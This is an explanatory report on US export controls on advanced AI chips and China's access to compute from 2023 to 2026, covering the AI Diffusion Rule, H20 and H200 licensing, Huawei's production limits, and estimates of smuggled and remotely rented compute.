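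Memory stacks are hard to make. A manufacturer thins the layers, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and bonds them together, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of success, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 66% do if the chance falls to 95%. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Chinese firms could make HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues named memory as the bottleneck for Huawei's chips. IFP estimated China's AI chip output in 2025 at 1% to 4% of American production, and blamed shortages of both advanced dies and memory. However, the memory limit came more than two years after the first chip rule, and Huawei had bought large stocks of Korean memory by then, which delayed the effect.

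### Clusters in the Gulf

Controls on China did not determine which other countries would get chips. By 2024 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were planning data centres large enough to train leading models. They had money and energy and could issue permits quickly, while developers in the United States were waiting for grid connections. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) warns that nondemocratic countries with these advantages could overtake the United States in compute if nothing is done to prevent it.

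Part of the worry was still that chips in the Gulf could be diverted to China, or that Chinese firms could rent them. G42, the main Emirati AI company, had used Huawei equipment, and agreed to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. But a large cluster in Abu Dhabi would pose risks even if no Chinese company used it. The host government could cut its power or threaten to. Anyone who got into the building or its network could copy the parameters of a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. And if other countries held enough compute, Washington could no longer expect American rules to govern the most capable systems.

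The prospect of the Gulf overtaking the United States rested on planned capacity, most of which did not yet exist. Still, a data centre takes only a few years to build and is hard to move afterwards, so officials had reason to decide early. Since October 2023 BIS had been able to refuse any large shipment of advanced chips to the Gulf, but it had no policy on how many chips were too many.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

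On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with defined exceptions. It was the first US attempt to govern how compute is distributed across the world, whereas earlier rules had specified who should be denied it. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with caps.

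| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No cap |
| About 120 countries | India, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | National cap, with exceptions |
| Adversaries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | No access |

The national cap for the three years from 2025 to 2027 was a total processing performance of 790 million, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 each. A data centre in Johor with 20,000 B200s, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, would have used up Malaysia's allowance for all three years. A government could roughly double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap, which spared universities and most businesses. But smugglers could exploit this exemption by setting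 up several companies and ordering through each.

Larger projects depended on who ran them. BIS offered data centre operators two kinds of authorisation:

- A company with headquarters in the United States or an exempt ally could get a universal authorisation and build in most of the world without further licences. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the exempt countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
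- A company from a capped country could get a national authorisation, which let it build up to about 320,000 H100e in a given country by the end of 2027.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so under the 7% limit it could have put at most 350,000 in the Emirates. Operators also had to meet US federal cybersecurity standards, guard their buildings, vet their staff and suppliers, and report on their chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of the rule required compliance after 120 days, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gave operators a year to meet three of the security conditions.

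The last part of the rule concerned model weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model without needing the chips that trained it. BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and the exempt allies. Twenty thousand H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 145 days to perform that many operations. Published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them. The US government returned to controlling models directly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

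### For and against the caps

The case for the rule is that if only China faces limits, every other country is a possible route for chips to reach it, and BIS has to judge buyers one at a time with little information. A national cap limits the damage from a wrong judgement. It also gives cloud companies a reason to police their customers, since they could lose an authorisation worth billions. The limits on each company's foreign share were meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, even if the Gulf offered cheaper power. Because no rival could match Nvidia's quality and volume, the United States would probably never have more leverage than it did then.

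On the day the rule was published, Nvidia said the Biden administration had drafted it in secret and without proper review by Congress, and that it would weaken American competitiveness by dictating how companies sell ordinary computing products abroad. Oracle warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but wanted the caps removed, arguing that customers in capped countries would doubt they could get enough chips in future and look elsewhere.

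The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU. The rule exempted ten member states but not the other seventeen, although goods move freely among them. Polish ministers objected to Poland's place in the capped group, since it is a NATO member and buys much of its weaponry from the United States. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore had similar reasons to object. Egan reports that even close allies have called for compute that does not depend on the United States, and argues that relying heavily on restrictions encourages other countries to build alternatives.

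The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short term because, by IFP's estimates, China could not make enough AI chips for itself, let alone for 120 other countries. It is more persuasive over a decade, because a government that expects to be short of American chips has a reason to fund a substitute now. The allies' objection was stronger, since BIS needed their help to enforce the controls on China. The caps were also badly suited to a fast-growing market. Fifty thousand H100e was about a third of one percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, and that share would have kept shrinking until the caps expired at the end of 2027.

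### An unenforced rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Gibson Dunn, another law firm, had advised clients to prepare in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), because it expected the concerns behind the rule to motivate the Trump administration too. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

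President Trump was in the Gulf that week, and his administration announced large AI deals there. Egan reports that the Emirati deal provided for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were all B200s, a year's imports would equal about 1.25 million H100e, 25 times the three-year national cap. G42's one-fifth share alone would be five times the cap. American companies would run most of the rest, which kept part of the old rule's logic, but Washington now set the terms country by country.

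BIS told its enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore the Diffusion Rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The caps and the control on model weights stayed in the published regulations, unenforced, until BIS issued the notice rescinding them in November 2026 and turned to rented compute instead. The October 2023 thresholds remained in force throughout, although the government changed its mind several times about whether to allow H20 sales to China.

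## The dispute over selling chips to China, 2025 to mid-2026

DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, changed the argument over chip controls with two models. It released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule. Within days, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single session because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

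### What DeepSeek's figures measured

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The work takes about 57 days on that many chips.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reports for V3 are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each parameter used, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for that run, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is ordinary for this hardware.

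But $5.6 million is the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and the smaller experiments it used to choose its design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes wages, the cost of R1 and the purchase of the chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips in this cluster alone would have cost $50 million to $60 million. Many news reports nevertheless misleadingly compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

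Those who thought the controls had failed had a good case. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in mid-2024. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped calculation and data transfer so well that the H800's slower links caused almost no delay. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, which is faster than the usual 16-bit. A company with unlimited chips would have had less reason to make these optimizations.

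Supporters of the controls answered that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule allowed, so the result showed a flaw in a limit that BIS had already replaced. They also argued that efficiency gains help everyone, because DeepSeek had published its methods and a laboratory with twenty times the chips could use them to train a larger model or serve more customers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that January that the cost of any given level of ability was already falling several-fold a year and that V3 was roughly on that trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei was not neutral, but DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

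DeepSeek's V3 showed that a Chinese company could train a strong model despite limits on chips. It is much weaker evidence on whether the limits slow such a company down, because nobody knows how many more experiments DeepSeek would have run with more hardware. In Washington, the episode mostly helped those who wanted tighter rules. The Associated Press article *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue* says the episode renewed concern over what China might do with advanced chips. The best chip still on legal sale there was Nvidia's H20.

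### The H20 and the trade war

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and placed the same requirement on AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Sales of both to China stopped. Nvidia estimated the cost at $5.5 billion. The administration cited national security, although the H20 had been just under the export limits since 2023.

A trade war began the same month. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to well over 100%, and China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in electric motors, including those in cars and missiles. Some carmakers ran short within weeks. The two governments cut tariffs in May and then negotiated over magnets.

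In July Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC the decision was linked to the agreement on magnets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). American officials had long insisted that export controls were not negotiable. Relaxing one in return for magnets gave Beijing good reason to ask for more.

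In August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%, and called the H20 obsolete. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips" and should rest on security alone. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the payment was probably unconstitutional, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If it survived, he expected that either other valuable exports could face the same charge, or the government would apply it only when it relaxed a control, trading security for revenue.

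The revenue from the deal was small. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD reportedly sharing 15% of their China GPU revenue* calculates that 15% of the two companies' recent annual revenue in China would be less than $3.5 billion, and the deal covered only the chips that needed licences.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the H200

Some in Congress wanted a firmer rule. In autumn 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargo. Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and several Republican senators on 3 December, and that Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress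 planned to drop the restrictions on chip sales. The final defence law did not include the act. On 4 December, six senators from both parties introduced a new bill that would have barred licences, for at least 30 months, for any chip better than those already allowed.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so its performance score was far above the level at which BIS normally refused licences. The administration argued that the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip at the time, and two behind by the autumn of 2026.

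BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) set out the conditions:

- A company could ship China no more than half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
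- The exports could not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer had to have export compliance procedures and screen its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.

The chips had to pass through the United States, so the government could charge a 25% tariff when they entered. The tariff replaced the 15% payment for the H200, and an import duty is easier to defend than an export tax.

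IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that the second condition preserved the aim of the GAIN AI Act. But the condition was part of a rule that BIS could interpret and change without a vote in Congress.

### 879,000 approvals and few deliveries

For most of 2026, the public knew little about how BIS applied the rule. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export control law to publish the licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

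The committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Together they received 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds that, of the four, only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its licence.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | On the Pentagon list when licensed? |
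|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | No, relisted June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, relisted June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, relisted June 2026 |
| All buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 | |

BIS's own volume limit may explain why it approved only a quarter of the requests. In March 2026 IFP had estimated that limit from sales data. It assumed that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025 and that 75% of them had gone to American data centres. Half of the American share is about 787,500. Adding AMD's chips and an allowance for error gave a ceiling between 817,000 and one million, and the 879,000 approvals fall inside that range.

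Chips approved for sale to China have not necessarily been shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

Deliveries then grew. Nvidia's licensed sales to China of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the three months to late October. IFP says Nvidia was reportedly offering Chinese buyers a price of about $27,000 a chip. At that price, the sales would amount to some 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. Yet CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from early November, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000,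 which would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have booked the sale of chips that customers could not yet collect, or the two unnamed people who gave the 600,000 figure may have been wrong.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China altogether. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang had resigned the week before, over personal relationships that brought new scrutiny to the company's business in China.

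### Whether sales keep China dependent and slow Huawei

Huang had long argued that the United States gains from selling. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. One of his reasons concerned CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most AI developers use. Moving a large training system to another company's chips can take months. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Chinese models and the products that other countries build on them run best on American hardware. Nvidia compared the alternative to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier and the United States had no comparable company.

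Chinese developers want to stay with Nvidia. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. But this weakens the case for selling them the H200, since they kept writing for CUDA for more than three years when Nvidia could not sell them its best chips.

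Sales in China also help pay for research in the United States, but this argument for allowing them was much weaker by the autumn of 2026 than in 2022. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's profit more than doubled to $65.3 billion, and licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of revenue. Even if Nvidia had delivered all 879,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the $24 billion would equal about a fifth of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia would have earned much of that money elsewhere, because it could sell everything it made.

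Huang told senators that restrictions only help Chinese firms such as Huawei, because every order Nvidia loses gives a rival money and experience. Whether this is true depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei has spare factory capacity and too few customers, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes a sale from Huawei. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the H200 adds to China's total compute.

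Huawei seems to have been unable to make enough AI chips to meet demand in 2025 and 2026. Its shipments were growing, but from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside forecasts were several times higher, but even those were well short of Chinese demand. IFP estimated that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China's own factories could supply in 2026. Huawei's growth began before the H20 ban, while Chinese companies were buying well over a million H20s.

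Part of that growth also depended on foreign suppliers. News reports had suggested that Trump allowed H200 sales partly because of Huawei's progress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, responded in a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He said Huawei had built the chip in question with parts it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip, which would rely on Chinese factories, would probably be a step backwards. If he is right, Huawei's rise in 2025 owed more to poor enforcement of the export controls than to any stimulus from them.

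Over a longer period, the controls probably do speed up Chinese chipmaking. They leave Chinese designers with customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which has attracted investors. Moore Threads, a chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised $1.13 billion in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose 500% on the first day. Shares of Cambricon, another designer, had risen 144% in a year. But money for designers does not by itself produce advanced factories or high-bandwidth memory, which separate US controls restrict. The Chinese government was also trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began, having set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and selling H200s to China would not have ended that policy.

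### What it costs to supply China

Mast argued against selling the chips on strategic grounds at a January 2026 hearing on the AI race with China. He said AI helps to improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). On this view, a small gain in computing power today has a growing effect later. Nextgov reports that lawmakers and witnesses there disputed fears that China was about to overtake the United States, but all warned that more American chips could greatly speed up China's commercial and military AI.

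Compute is scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA. That was three times the price a year earlier. It works out to over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while Nvidia was reportedly asking $27,000 for the chip alone. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 879,000 of them would add nearly a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can access.

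Whether selling those chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers depends on when Nvidia made them. IFP, which has argued against the sales, finds only weak evidence that exports from existing stock reduce the American supply. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and it reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s late that year. American companies wanted the newer Blackwell chips. But the rent for an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, and online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, so an American buyer might well have bought the chips at the price charged to Chinese buyers.

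New production is different, because the H200 needs the same scarce inputs as better chips. In late 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times what the company could supply. TSMC's advanced packaging was oversubscribed, and all three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their whole output for 2026. Memory allows the clearest calculation. An H200 uses six stacks of the same type of memory that goes into a B200, and a B200 uses eight:

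100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks = 75,000 B200s

A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200, by IFP's figures. For each H200 made for China, American buyers therefore lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more stacks and that Nvidia would otherwise have used all of the stacks in B200s for Americans.

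The effect on the lead is larger than it looks from the absolute numbers. The loss of 170,000 H100-equivalents is about 1.2% of the American stock of roughly 14 million, while the corresponding gain of 100,000 is 3.6% of China's 2.8 million.

Nvidia's behaviour supports IFP's reasoning. It made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, while it waited for Beijing to allow imports. Two weeks later Huang said production for China was starting again. Under a strict reading of the January rule, BIS could have licensed almost no newly made H200s, because Nvidia could not fill its American orders for better chips. But the old stock and the 250,000 new chips total about 950,000, so Nvidia could have covered nearly all the approvals with chips it already had.

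### Beijing's limits on imports

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to build tracking into exported chips. Chinese state media then called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few orders followed.

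Beijing treated the H200 similarly. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But China did let some in, and CNA reported that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over a few months in 2026. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

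That division makes industrial sense. Chinese chips and software lag furthest in training, so a ban on foreign chips there would hold back China's best laboratories. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips, because engineers can adapt a finished model to a new chip and then run it on thousands of them. This gives Huawei and its rivals a large and steady market. Chinese designers need the income, as well as customers who will find the faults in their software.

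Beijing also had reason to doubt the supply. Over eight months in 2025, Washington had banned the H20, allowed it again for a fee and then offered the far better H200. A Chinese company that built its business on H200s could lose its supplier in the next tariff dispute. Lutnick had said publicly in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. For Beijing, self-sufficiency means no foreign government can use chips to pressure it. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors.

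Much of this has to be inferred from the Chinese government's actions. Chinese ministries have published no import policy for the H200 and did not answer Reuters' questions, so the reports of limits on quantity rely on unnamed sources. The government may also have held back approvals to gain leverage in trade talks, or to see whether Washington would make a better offer.

The policy has hurt Chinese AI companies, which wanted far more chips than either government would allow. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s were reaching mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

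## How China obtains compute under the controls

Chinese companies get AI compute in four ways. They buy chips designed by Chinese companies, import foreign chips legally, buy smuggled chips, and rent chips in other countries over a network (remote access). In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated each source separately to reach its total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

| Source | Estimate, H100e | Range, H100e | Share of total | Main evidence |
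|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | Company reports and chip specifications |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% | Court cases and press investigations |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | Reported leases, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

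Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Nvidia and AMD publish their sales, so the true figure for legal imports is probably within 25% of the estimate. The range for smuggled chips is much wider, with the high end seven times the low end, because smugglers don't publish their sales.

By October 2026, the Institute for Progress put China's total AI compute at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times reports that remote access made up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips a fifth. That leaves about 2.6 million H100e for Chinese-designed chips and legal imports, almost twice ChinaTalk's April count for the two. The increase presumably reflects both real growth and a difference in method.

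### Chips designed in China

Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Patel and colleagues arrived at a similar number of Ascends, 1.31 million over 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but each is equivalent to 0.15 of an H100, so together they add only 70,500 H100e. It is unclear how close any of these chips come to their advertised speed in practice.

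SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer in Shanghai, makes most of Huawei's processors. It has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC prints its finest circuits with older machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. That wavelength is too long to print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC splits a layer of the circuit into several patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. The method works for chips of the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC also first made without EUV, but it gets much harder with each finer generation.

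The resulting defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall at random and 80% of phone processors measuring 100 square millimetres work, 0.8⁶, or 26%, of dies six times as large will work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that was also 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre production in September 2026, compared with 90% at TSMC. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC used a relatively small part of its capacity for Ascend chips because phone processors made better business sense.

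Memory is the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, has started to produce HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable. In an eight-layer stack, a success rate of about 82% per layer would produce that yield (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.2). For a processor that needs eight good stacks, CXMT would have to make 40 on average.

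Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets almost three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplied, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI sets Huawei's upper limit higher, at just under 4%, presumably because Huawei could still use foreign memory.

Many "domestic" chips are only partly Chinese. Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, said that Huawei built its chip with illegally obtained Taiwanese and Korean parts. Other Chinese designers have also used foreign factories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese suppliers could deliver at most 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a million of them from overseas factories. Chinese demand that year was well over 5 million.

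Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ widely. The Financial Times expected 1.6 million chips, which would equal 800,000 H100e if each had half the speed of an H100, about the speed of the new Ascend 950 series. IFP, cited by the Hudson Institute, estimated the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100e. One possible reason for the gap is that SMIC can make more dies than Huawei has memory for. Even the higher forecast is less than a twentieth of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that IFP expected American companies to produce.

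Huawei seems to sell all the AI chips it can make. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand and so had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images provide a rare independent check on how many of these chips are in use. Huawei has built one of China's largest data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 81,000 H100e. The first AI building was running in June 2025, another in May 2026 and a third by August. Analysts inferred this partly from the cooling fans, whose spinning blades leave coloured streaks in satellite images because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment.

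Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the analysts estimated the number of chips by first counting and measuring the cooling units to find how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a fair guide to power. The analysts then used Huawei's sales and the usual delay between sale and use to work out which chips it was likely to have installed, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The cooling for four buildings, one of them not yet running, could handle 286 megawatts. That agrees reasonably well with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

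The power estimate is more certain than the chip count, because nobody can see inside the building. Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of the rack space was full, which is the reported occupancy rate for the whole district. If Huawei had filled every rack, the chip count would be almost a third higher.

Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so that doesn't explain the difference. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Chinese chips, so a Chinese data centre would provide about 40% of the compute of an American one with the same power supply.

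DeepSeek plans a comparable site in the same region. According to TechNode (2026), it intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there. That would come to about 80,000 H100e. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek wants the 950DTs for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

### Legal imports

H20s make up nearly half of the legally imported compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The H800s that Nvidia sold before October 2023 add 116,000 H100e, and A100s from before the first controls add 62,000. The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to guess how many went to China. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so they are easier to trace in its accounts.

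The estimate leaves out the H200, which few Chinese customers had received by then. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong reached the mainland, they would more than double the compute China had legally imported since 2020. But US rules require Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reports.

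Chinese companies have also turned to weaker products that need no licence. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, and ordered over 6 million of the RTX Pro 5500, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The gaming and workstation cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, when a model processes the user's prompt before answering.

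### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed study of smuggling. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then resold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from diversions and once from resales. The two estimates should roughly agree, since they measure the same chips.

The researchers collected allegations of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary company. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers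 in China, all from April and May 2025, but it also alleges that the intermediary had no capacity to use the servers it bought and that most of them went to China. The other case involves about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported but that Nvidia did not find in Megaspeed's data centres.

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, much smuggling never comes to light. The diversion estimate corrects for both:

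smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Epoch AI had no single value for most of these inputs, so it gave each a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random. As a simplified example, suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, for a total of 191,000 H100e. A 20% discount for inaccurate reports lowers this to 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling came to light, the true total would be 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. It would be about 1.5 million if a tenth came to light, and about 190,000 if four-fifths did.

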